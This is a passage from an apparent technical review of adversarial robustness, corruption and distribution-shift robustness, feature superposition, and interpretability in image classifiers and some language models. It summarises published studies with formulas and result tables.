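When Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so frequency is probably not the whole explanation. They suggested that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog and contrast as harder to obtain than robustness to noise, and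 notes that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of photographs.

Adversarial perturbations can also contain low frequencies. PGD perturbations were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies for an ordinary network, but were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images, for an adversarially trained one. An attacker can therefore find harmful changes that survive a low-pass filter, which helps explain why defences such as JPEG compression fail. A filter can improve corruption robustness without giving real protection against attacks.

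The AutoAugment results show that the trade-off between noise and fog is avoidable. Yin and colleagues removed the method's brightness and contrast transformations because both appear in the benchmark. It still improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, even though its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on unaltered images. Training on many kinds of change apparently keeps a network from exchanging one dependence for another.

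### When adversarial training strengthens shortcuts

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on the background, such as the sofas in the cat photographs. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this problem with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. Core features determine the correct answer, while spurious ones only correlate with it. They proved that the average squared error under attack equals

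c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, θ stands for the model's weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the most that an attack can shift the prediction. For an L2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the straight-line length of the weights, and for an L∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose the cat's shape and the sofa predict the label equally well in the training data. A model could put a weight of 1 on shape and ignore the sofa, or put a weight of 0.5 on each. The damage from an L2 attack is proportional to the length of the weight vector, which is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Using the sofa therefore reduces the damage by 29%, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. The damage from an L∞ attack is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both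 cases, so using the sofa doesn't reduce it. Using the sofa would help if that feature varied on a larger scale, because the model could then give it a smaller weight.

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained networks on five image collections. These networks consistently relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, and the effect was stronger after L2 training than after L∞ training, as the linear model predicts. In another experiment, shortcuts in the training data improved accuracy under attack as long as they still held in the test images. Removing a shortcut could therefore make a network more vulnerable to attacks, the opposite of what the transfer reading predicts.

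*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) qualifies this result by identifying conditions in which small perturbations help. Its simplified procedure has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on data in which a spurious feature usually agrees with the label.
2. Perturb the training data against this classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data.
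3. Compare the two classifiers on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on the new data depends on how easily each feature separates the classes. For a feature whose class averages lie at μ and −μ, the study measures this separability as m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ describes the spread within a class. If the spurious feature separates the classes more easily than the core feature and agrees with the label very often, training with either L2 or L∞ perturbations can lower accuracy. Training with L∞ perturbations can raise accuracy if the spurious correlation is moderate or the core feature separates the classes more easily. L2 perturbations showed no consistent benefit.

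Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, produced the same pattern. However, the experiments used only linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. Nobody can easily measure how separable a cat's shape is from its background in real photographs, so the theory can't yet predict whether adversarial training will help with a particular collection of photographs.

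These findings may explain why adversarial training improves accuracy on new photographs so little. It makes a network rely less on fine patterns but can make it rely more on backgrounds, and either may be different in new photographs. Fragile patterns can also remain useful when the data change, as Mouton and colleagues found with chest X-rays, so relying on them less can reduce accuracy.

### Recent versions of adversarial training

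In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), networks with similar robust accuracy differ in their accuracy on corrupted images. If robustness to attacks carried over to corruptions, these networks should do about equally well on both kinds of test relative to one another. The paper's method, Generalist, trains separate copies of a network for different tasks and periodically averages their weights. The table compares one version of it, which combines ordinary and L∞ adversarial training, with other methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same small network. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the corruptions are at their most severe level.

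| Training method | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | 82.0% | 48.3% | 53.9% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 45.8% |
| Generalist | 89.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| TRADES | 87.9% | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| Average of L∞ and L2 losses | 85.6% | 39.5% | 74.0% |
| E-AT | 72.7% | 35.0% | 36.8% |

MSD and Generalist were equally accurate under attack, but their accuracy on corrupted images differed by 32 points. RMC was the most robust to attacks and among the worst on corruptions. Some of these figures need checking, because MSD scored 48% on a second collection of corrupted images with this network and 86% with a larger one, so something may have gone wrong in training or testing. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it can't show whether any of the methods improved or reduced robustness to corruptions.

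The benefit of adversarial training also shrinks when the photographs change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 706 robust networks with attacks on familiar and shifted images. Under distribution shift, robustness fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 networks tested with L∞ attacks, 31% for those tested with L2 attacks, and 24% for ImageNet networks. Robustness on shifted images usually rose with robustness on familiar ones, in an almost perfectly linear relationship. Improvements in adversarial robustness therefore carry over to attacks on shifted images, which is a narrower kind of transfer than better accuracy on shifted images without an attack.

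Most of the experiments above used convolutional networks, and other designs may respond differently. *RobustART*, a benchmark of network designs and training methods, reports that adversarial training greatly improved two other designs, Transformers and MLP-Mixers, both in accuracy on unaltered images and in every kind of robustness measured. But it also reports that, among networks of similar size, convolutional ones were the most robust to natural noise and the least robust to adversarial attacks, which is a reason to doubt that networks with one kind of robustness generally have the other.

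### Does better handling of new data protect against attacks?

More varied training data was the only treatment in Taori and colleagues' comparison that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case, a network trained with an extra 300 million images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected from its ordinary accuracy. Gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points of effective robustness.

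These gains don't seem to protect models from attacks. Robustness to PGD and robustness on ImageNetV2 have a correlation of −0.05, which is evidence that improving either one doesn't improve the other. Fort's successful attack on a CLIP-based detector is more direct evidence, because CLIP had learned from a very large collection of images and captions.

Extra data is more useful when combined with adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adversarial robustness improved with more synthetic training images and larger networks, but levelled off near 90%. It levelled off partly because some of the altered images fool people too, so their original labels are no longer clearly correct.

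Zimmerli and colleagues' own experiments covered 36 networks with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often a change made a network misclassify an image it had previously got right. Across all the networks, the average failure rate in per cent followed

55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(x),

where x is the number of training images. Ten times as much data therefore lowered the failure rate by only about 3 points, and some of that may be due to network size, because the larger networks tended to have more training data. A tenfold increase in network size lowered it by 13 points. The quality of the data mattered too. DINOv2, which learned from a carefully selected collection without labels, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. Networks trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close to this figure but did not beat it.

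The study calls all its changes adversarial attacks, but they included noise, fog, artistic renditions and coloured shapes laid over the picture. It did not limit the size of the changes or use the network's gradients to make them. The results are therefore better evidence about corruptions and distribution shift than about small adversarial perturbations. Transfer was limited even between similar changes. A network trained on pictures overlaid with coloured shapes learned to cope with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colours.

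Large training sets also make corruption benchmarks harder to interpret. According to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), the creators of a newer benchmark argue that the standard ImageNet corruptions are often no longer out-of-distribution for networks trained on web images. Such a network may do well on foggy pictures because it was trained on many of them.

Larger networks do better on most of these tests, again partly because they are better classifiers. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually increases changes such as snow or a cartoon style, found that larger networks were more robust and attributed some of the effect to their higher accuracy on familiar images. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite evidence that larger networks are generally more accurate on ImageNet under AutoAttack. But *RobustART* found that for some lightweight designs, a larger network or more training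 data reduced robustness.

### The interventions compared

The table summarises the effects of each intervention on image classifiers. A dash means that none of these studies measured the effect.

| Intervention | Small adversarial changes | Corruptions | Natural distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Large gain | Usually gains on noise and blur, losses on fog and contrast | Little gain on most new photographs; some on renditions; more reliance on backgrounds |
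| Training on random noise | Moderate gain | Large gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast | ImageNet-A accuracy rises from 1.3% to 2.1% |
| Low-pass filter | Little protection expected | Gains on noise and blur, losses on fog and contrast | – |
| Varied data augmentation | – | Gains on nearly all types with AutoAugment | Gain on renditions with DeepAugment and AugMix; little on most other sets |
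| More varied training data | Little protection alone; helps adversarial training | Modest gains, perhaps because the data include similar images | Small, inconsistent gains on new photographs; larger ones on renditions |
| Larger networks | Gains in most comparisons | Gains in most comparisons | Gains, partly through higher ordinary accuracy |

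## Can overlapping internal features explain both failures?

Neural networks may represent more features than they can keep separate, so that activating one feature partly activates others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that attackers can exploit this overlap. The overlap clearly makes small artificial networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If it matters in real networks too, unusual combinations of ordinary features should also cause errors, and some adversarial and out-of-distribution failures would share a cause. The evidence for this shared cause is thin, and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly on photographs.

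### Features as directions

A hidden layer with 500 units turns a photograph into 500 activations, or one point in a 500-dimensional space. Many researchers who study networks' internals assume that each learned feature, such as whiskers or green leaves, corresponds to a direction in this space. Under this assumption, the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features in the photograph, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Ilyas and colleagues define "feature" more broadly, as any function of the image.

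A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network can represent many more features if there is some overlap between their directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It works best when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input, because they then rarely interfere with one another.

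They demonstrated it with a toy model that compresses a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were usually present, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

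The cost of superposition is interference, the false activation of one feature by others whose directions overlap with it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads out for feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is its activation. The readout is the feature's own activation plus every other activation, weighted by how much the two directions overlap.

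Suppose the target feature is a dog's snout, which is absent from the cat photograph. Three other features are present at full strength, and each overlaps with the snout feature by 0.05, so together they add 0.15 to its readout. The network can learn to ignore this small value, for example with a negative bias that removes anything below 0.2. But if an attacker changes a hundred overlapping features by 0.1 each, all in the direction that raises the readout, they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the network detects a snout at half strength. If the changes had random signs, most would cancel, and the typical total would be only 0.05.

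This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, with hidden features in place of colour values. In the linear account the harmful weights are given, but here they are a side effect of storing too many features in too few dimensions.

### Changing the amount of superposition

In a toy model without superposition, the weights that connect the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can exploit every ε. Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and m is the number of hidden dimensions. Superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data, so more training examples of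 the same kind would not remove the weakness.

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, using data that ranged from every feature always being present to each being present 10% of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and more superposition generally led to greater vulnerability. Greater vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error, because these models don't classify their inputs.

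The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. This may be because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few small contributions to add up.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore ran the experiment in reverse, training new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition this way, but they needed attacks 80% as long as the input to eliminate it.

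The robust models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total amount.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the pattern of overlaps could predict the attack itself. In their artificial task, each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after any change and be sure that a successful attack had not altered it. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class:

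h = Wₑx, z = W_d h.

They proved that, for a given L2 length, the change δ that most increases the lead of class k over class j satisfies

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where wₖ is the row of W_d that computes the score for class k. The proof is short. The change shifts the lead by (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀWₑδ, and a product of this kind is largest when δ points the same way as the vector that multiplies it. In the trained networks, the inputs for each class had nearly the same direction as the row that computes its score. An attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ.

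Attacks found by PGD closely matched the predicted direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and here it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. But this match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is built from vectors of the form Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) whether or not any features overlap.

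The experiments that varied the overlap are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to keep the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The table shows robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension increased.

| Size of the network's hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
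|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

### Why attacks transfer

Features that often occur together interfere often, so training tends to move their directions apart. Stevinson and colleagues used this effect to control how much the arrangement of seven classes in two dimensions varied between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotations, and 98%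 transferred. The researchers also proved that rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change the best attack.

Overlapping features may help reconcile two earlier findings. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same photographs, but Nakkiran constructed some that fooled only one network. Networks could share the overlaps that correlations in the data force on them but differ in their other overlaps. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that perturbations activate combinations of useful features, which would explain why a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples.

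### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small patches, and passed the output through a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared how much the perturbation changed each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, since an attack affects those by design. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

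The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The accuracy under attack is for PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions for the ten classes | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
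| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The prediction worked well when the classes were crowded together and poorly when they had enough room. The same trend appeared on three other image collections and in two other network designs. It also appeared without a narrow layer. When strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

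However, the networks were about equally easy to fool at every width. Giving the classes five times as many dimensions cut the average overlap by 80% but raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on unaltered images did fall in the narrower networks. The result also suggests that overlap between classes mostly affects an attack's side effects on other classes, not whether the attack succeeds. Superposition in earlier layers could still be the main weakness, but the experiments did not measure superposition there.

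Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, which may be superposition in some networks but not in others. Tanay and Griffin's tilted linear classifier, for example, has adversarial examples but no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

### Do robust networks have less superposition?

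Researchers can't yet directly set the amount of superposition throughout a real network and measure how its robustness changes. In most layers, they don't know what the features are. They can only make networks more robust and then estimate how superposition has changed.

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18s, small convolutional networks, trained on ImageNet to resist L2 attacks of different sizes. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder with the same number of active features reproduced its activations. They interpret this as less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which could make them easier to reproduce however much the features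 overlap.

They also found that adversarial images activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD. We would expect this if an attack adds up many small contributions. But FGSM raised the average only to 128, so an attack doesn't always have this effect.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted a layer's effective features as

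F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. Four equally active features count as 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

The effect of adversarial training on this number depended on how hard the task was for the network. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the training should always lower the number. With two classes of simple images, it as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%. Larger networks tended to gain features, while smaller ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

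This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that robustness requires less superposition. But it doesn't rule out the whole account, because F counts features without measuring which ones overlap or how easily an attacker can activate them. A network could add features and still become more robust if the new overlaps were hard to exploit with small pixel changes. Bereska and colleagues caution that their counts depend on the quality of the autoencoders, and leave the causal question open.

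### What this predicts for natural outliers

Stevinson and colleagues describe attacks as activating features in combinations that natural data never produce. If the account is right, a natural input with an unusual combination of features should cause errors too, because interference doesn't depend on whether an attacker chose the combination.

The snout example shows how unusual the combination would have to be. Three features at full strength add 0.15, which the bias removes. At least five, all overlapping with the snout in the same direction, would be needed to exceed the cut-off of 0.2. With random signs, 16 features would typically add or subtract about 0.2. We would therefore expect more errors on crowded scenes with many features. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that when more features are present than the network's arrangement allows for, several different sets of features could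 explain the same activations.

A pair of features could also be enough if the two almost never occur together in training. Training then doesn't force them onto separate axes, and the toy model sometimes places such features in exactly opposite directions. Suppose whiskers and coral are such a pair. When only one is present, the network reads it correctly, because the ReLU turns the other's negative readout into zero. But in a photograph of a cat in front of an aquarium, the two activations cancel, and the network may detect neither whiskers nor coral.

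This prediction concerns unfamiliar inputs that combine known features in new ways, such as the cat by the aquarium, which still has a correct label. It applies much less to a fish whose features the network never learned, or to static. Kang and colleagues found that many unfamiliar inputs produce smaller representations than usual, whereas PGD activated nearly three times as many features in Gorton and Lewis's test. If superposition is a shared cause, it probably links adversarial examples to strange scenes rather than to unseen classes.

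Gorton and Lewis offer a way of thinking about the connection, which they stress is not a formal result. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the training data:

min over θ of E[I(x, y; θ)],

where I is the interference and θ the weights. Adversarial training keeps it low for the worst out-of-distribution data. Taken literally, this would mean that adversarial training protects against strange natural combinations as well. But it only covers data within a small distance of the training images, and putting a cat in front of an aquarium changes far more than that. This may be one reason why adversarial training helps so little with most new photographs.

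### Indirect tests

A direct test would measure the overlaps between features in a trained image classifier, collect unaltered photographs with rare combinations of those features, and check whether the errors occur where the overlaps are largest. No study seems to have done this. There is a similar gap for text. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

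The results for corrupted images in Stevinson and colleagues' table come closest to testing both kinds of failure in the same networks, and they don't support a link. At every width, accuracy on corrupted images was 85% to 87% of accuracy on unaltered ones, so greater overlap between classes did not make corruption more damaging. This test is limited because noise and blur are not unusual combinations of features, and the experiment varied only the overlap between classes at the end of the network.

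The best evidence for the prediction comes from language models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong without showing it the combinations. They estimated a direction for each concept separately and calculated

max over i of (1/n) Σ over j ≠ i of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

where a₁ to aₙ are the directions involved. For two directions, this is half the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

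Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial set of commands such as "jump left twice", and withheld some combinations from training. The models made more errors on new commands whose parts overlapped more, and differences in command length or in how often the parts occurred together did not account for this. They then gave three existing language models questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and used only questions for which the model knew both facts. When they grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Overlap also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, except for Chinese in the model Qwen2.5-14B.

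Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to the same compression that they believe makes adversarial examples possible. But they didn't change the overlaps to see whether the errors changed, so concepts with similar directions may be harder to combine for another reason, such as having similar meanings. A correlation between groups of questions is also usually much stronger than one between individual questions. And outside SCAN, nobody checked that the combinations were rare in the training data, so those inputs may not be out-of-distribution.

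The evidence from images is weaker. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) ran 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes through CLIP's image network. Pairs of features that activated more of the same units, such as a colour and a shape, tended to lie closer together in the network's output and to be easier to confuse, though the researchers describe the correlation as weak. The pictures were not chosen to contain rare combinations, and sharing units is only a rough measure of overlap.

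Even if superposition contributes to errors on new combinations, it need not make them inevitable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations from overlapping features and left certain combinations out of the training data. A classifier might be trained on feature 1 only alongside feature 2, then tested on it alongside feature 3. With up to 500 features, a linear classifier trained on the activations was right about 83% of the time on new combinations. A method that searched each input separately for a small set of features that could have produced it reached 92%. When the researchers gave this method the true feature directions, it reached about 97%, even with 10,000 features. The activations therefore still contained the information about the new combinations, and the errors came from how the linear classifier used them.

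## Does studying adversarial examples make models easier to interpret?

Adversarial examples have helped researchers find specific mistakes in what networks learn, and adversarial training makes some aspects of a network easier to interpret. These benefits are limited. Even highly robust networks often classify images differently from how people do, and the tools for studying a network's internals can fail on altered or unfamiliar inputs.

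Tomsett and colleagues argued that adversarial examples show where a model's learned boundaries differ from the ones its builders intended. For example, a pet classifier should separate cats from dogs roughly where people would. If it labels a slightly altered cat photograph "dog", its learned boundary runs between the original and the altered version, which belong on the same side. Tomsett and colleagues also expected that explaining a model's decisions would help researchers understand attacks on it.

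There are now four proposed links between interpretability and adversarial examples:

- Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be more robust, and more robust networks tend to be easier to interpret.
- Interpretability tools can help people design attacks, which tests whether the tools provide real understanding.
- Adversarial examples can reveal what a network has learned.
- Both kinds of research can search for harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss, such as deception.

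### Attacks that people can recognise

A PGD perturbation usually looks like noise, so it shows that a network makes a mistake but not what the network responded to. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, designed attacks that people can describe. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and altered its internal activations instead of the pixels of a photograph. In their most successful version, the generator produces a patch that covers a sixteenth of the photograph. The search minimises

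E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y_target)] + L_reg,

where δ is the change to the generator's activations, A inserts the resulting patch into photograph x at location l under a transformation t, C is the classifier, and L_reg discourages fine, noisy patterns. The average covers many photographs and positions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one picture. The change is plainly visible and has no small perturbation budget, but a bee with a patch beside it is still a bee.

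Patches that made an ImageNet network mistake bees for flies contained colourful circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that the network associated a bee near coloured balls with the class "fly". To test this, they pasted an ordinary traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence, but it classified the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. This test is better evidence that they understood the network than an explanation that only sounds plausible, because their prediction could have failed.

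The patches did more than depict the target class. When the researchers pasted in real photographs of that class instead, the network gave it an average probability of only 0.24%. They also printed the ten best of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, and the network still gave the target class an average probability of 31%.

It is less clear how often the method finds such mistakes. Casper and colleagues chose the objects by looking at the patches, tried up to ten natural pictures for most attacks, and showed the six strongest results from 50 photographs. They call the test a proof of concept. Still, a bee beside a traffic light is an unusual combination of ordinary objects, so in this case an adversarial search pointed to an error that a natural outlier might also cause. Ordinary pixel attacks rarely reveal such a specific error.

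Interpretability tools can guide attacks too. Casper and colleagues describe three earlier projects that studied what a network's units respond to, then used the findings to choose objects to paste into photographs. When they tried a similar approach to make a network mistake Indian elephants for African ones, it suggested no useful objects. The two species share many features, and the approach didn't take the original photograph into account.

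Knowing which parts of a model an attack relies on can also help with defence. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) describes attacks on classifiers that flag toxic text. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which ones affect the answer. They found that the attacks depended on a set of attention heads, which are components that pass information between words. Setting these heads' outputs to zero improved accuracy under attack and preserved it on ordinary text. A new attack on the altered classifier might find other weak heads, so the study gives stronger evidence that the original attacks depended on these heads than that disabling them is a reliable defence.

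### Readable gradients in robust networks

The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer, and we can display it as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that this picture looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it showed edges and other features that people would consider relevant. The researchers only scaled and clipped the gradient values, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate processing to get a readable picture from an ordinary network.

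Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with much larger budgets than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, for example, they raised the L∞ budget from 4/255 to about 32/255. The altered images for ordinary networks still looked like noisy versions of the originals. For robust networks, they often looked like members of the wrong class, so an attack on the cat photograph might give the cat a dog's muzzle. A person can then see what the network mistook for a dog, though after such a large change "dog" may no longer be the wrong label.

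A simplified case suggests why the gradients change. Suppose the pictures of cats and dogs form two Gaussian clouds with average pictures μ_cat and μ_dog and the same spread Σ. The most accurate linear classifier has weights proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ_cat − μ_dog).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives large weights to directions in which photographs hardly vary, so the weights may look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues showed that adversarial training with L2 attacks moves the learned Σ closer to the identity matrix as the attack budget grows. The gradient then points more directly from the average dog to the average cat, a difference people may be able to recognise.

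*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a related explanation based on the data manifold. It compares a network's gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which an image would become more typical of natural data. The two matched more closely in networks that were more robust to changes off the manifold. The study also identifies a range of "excessive" robustness that affects readability and accuracy differently, so training against ever larger perturbations won't necessarily keep improving the gradients.

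Readability can also cost accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a task with one strong feature, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many faint ones, which together are almost always right. When the strong feature is wrong, an accurate classifier has to trust the faint ones, but an attacker can reverse them. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of at most e on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

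e · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, the one we could easily understand, would score 95% on both measures, so in this task it must give up some accuracy.

### Looking inside a robust network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the last hidden layer, whose activations R(x) determine the class scores. They started from one photograph, x₁, and looked for a change δ that would make its activations match those of another, x₂:

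min over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph until a network's activations for it nearly matched those for a second photograph. In an ordinary network, the altered photograph could still look almost exactly like the original. This is a problem for interpretability, because similar activations needn't mean that two images show similar things. In an adversarially trained network, the altered photograph looked like the second one.

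This also worked with pictures of classes absent from the training data and with structured random patterns. A robust network that has no label for a fish may therefore still represent much of what the fish looks like. This result is more encouraging for unfamiliar inputs than those of most tests of adversarial training, but it doesn't show whether the network withholds a label from such inputs.

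Engstrom and colleagues also found that altering an image to increase a single activation produced a recognisable pattern in robust networks, but usually not in ordinary ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions, however, that claims that robust networks resemble human vision rest mostly on such visualisations.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether example images help people predict how units in a network will respond to new images. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

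Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. But natural photographs helped much more than synthetic images for every network, with scores of about 80%. Most differences between networks were not significant when natural photographs were used. Adversarial training evidently improves one interpretability method, but people may learn more from real photographs.

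A network's mechanism may also become simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from OpenAI, with and without attacks on its internal representations of words. Both copies could identify the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Elimadi then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections inside the network, that could reproduce this ability. The faithfulness of a circuit is

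F = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupt) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupt),

where Y measures the model's preference for the right name, and the corrupted inputs have the names swapped. A value of 100% means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference.

| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
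| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

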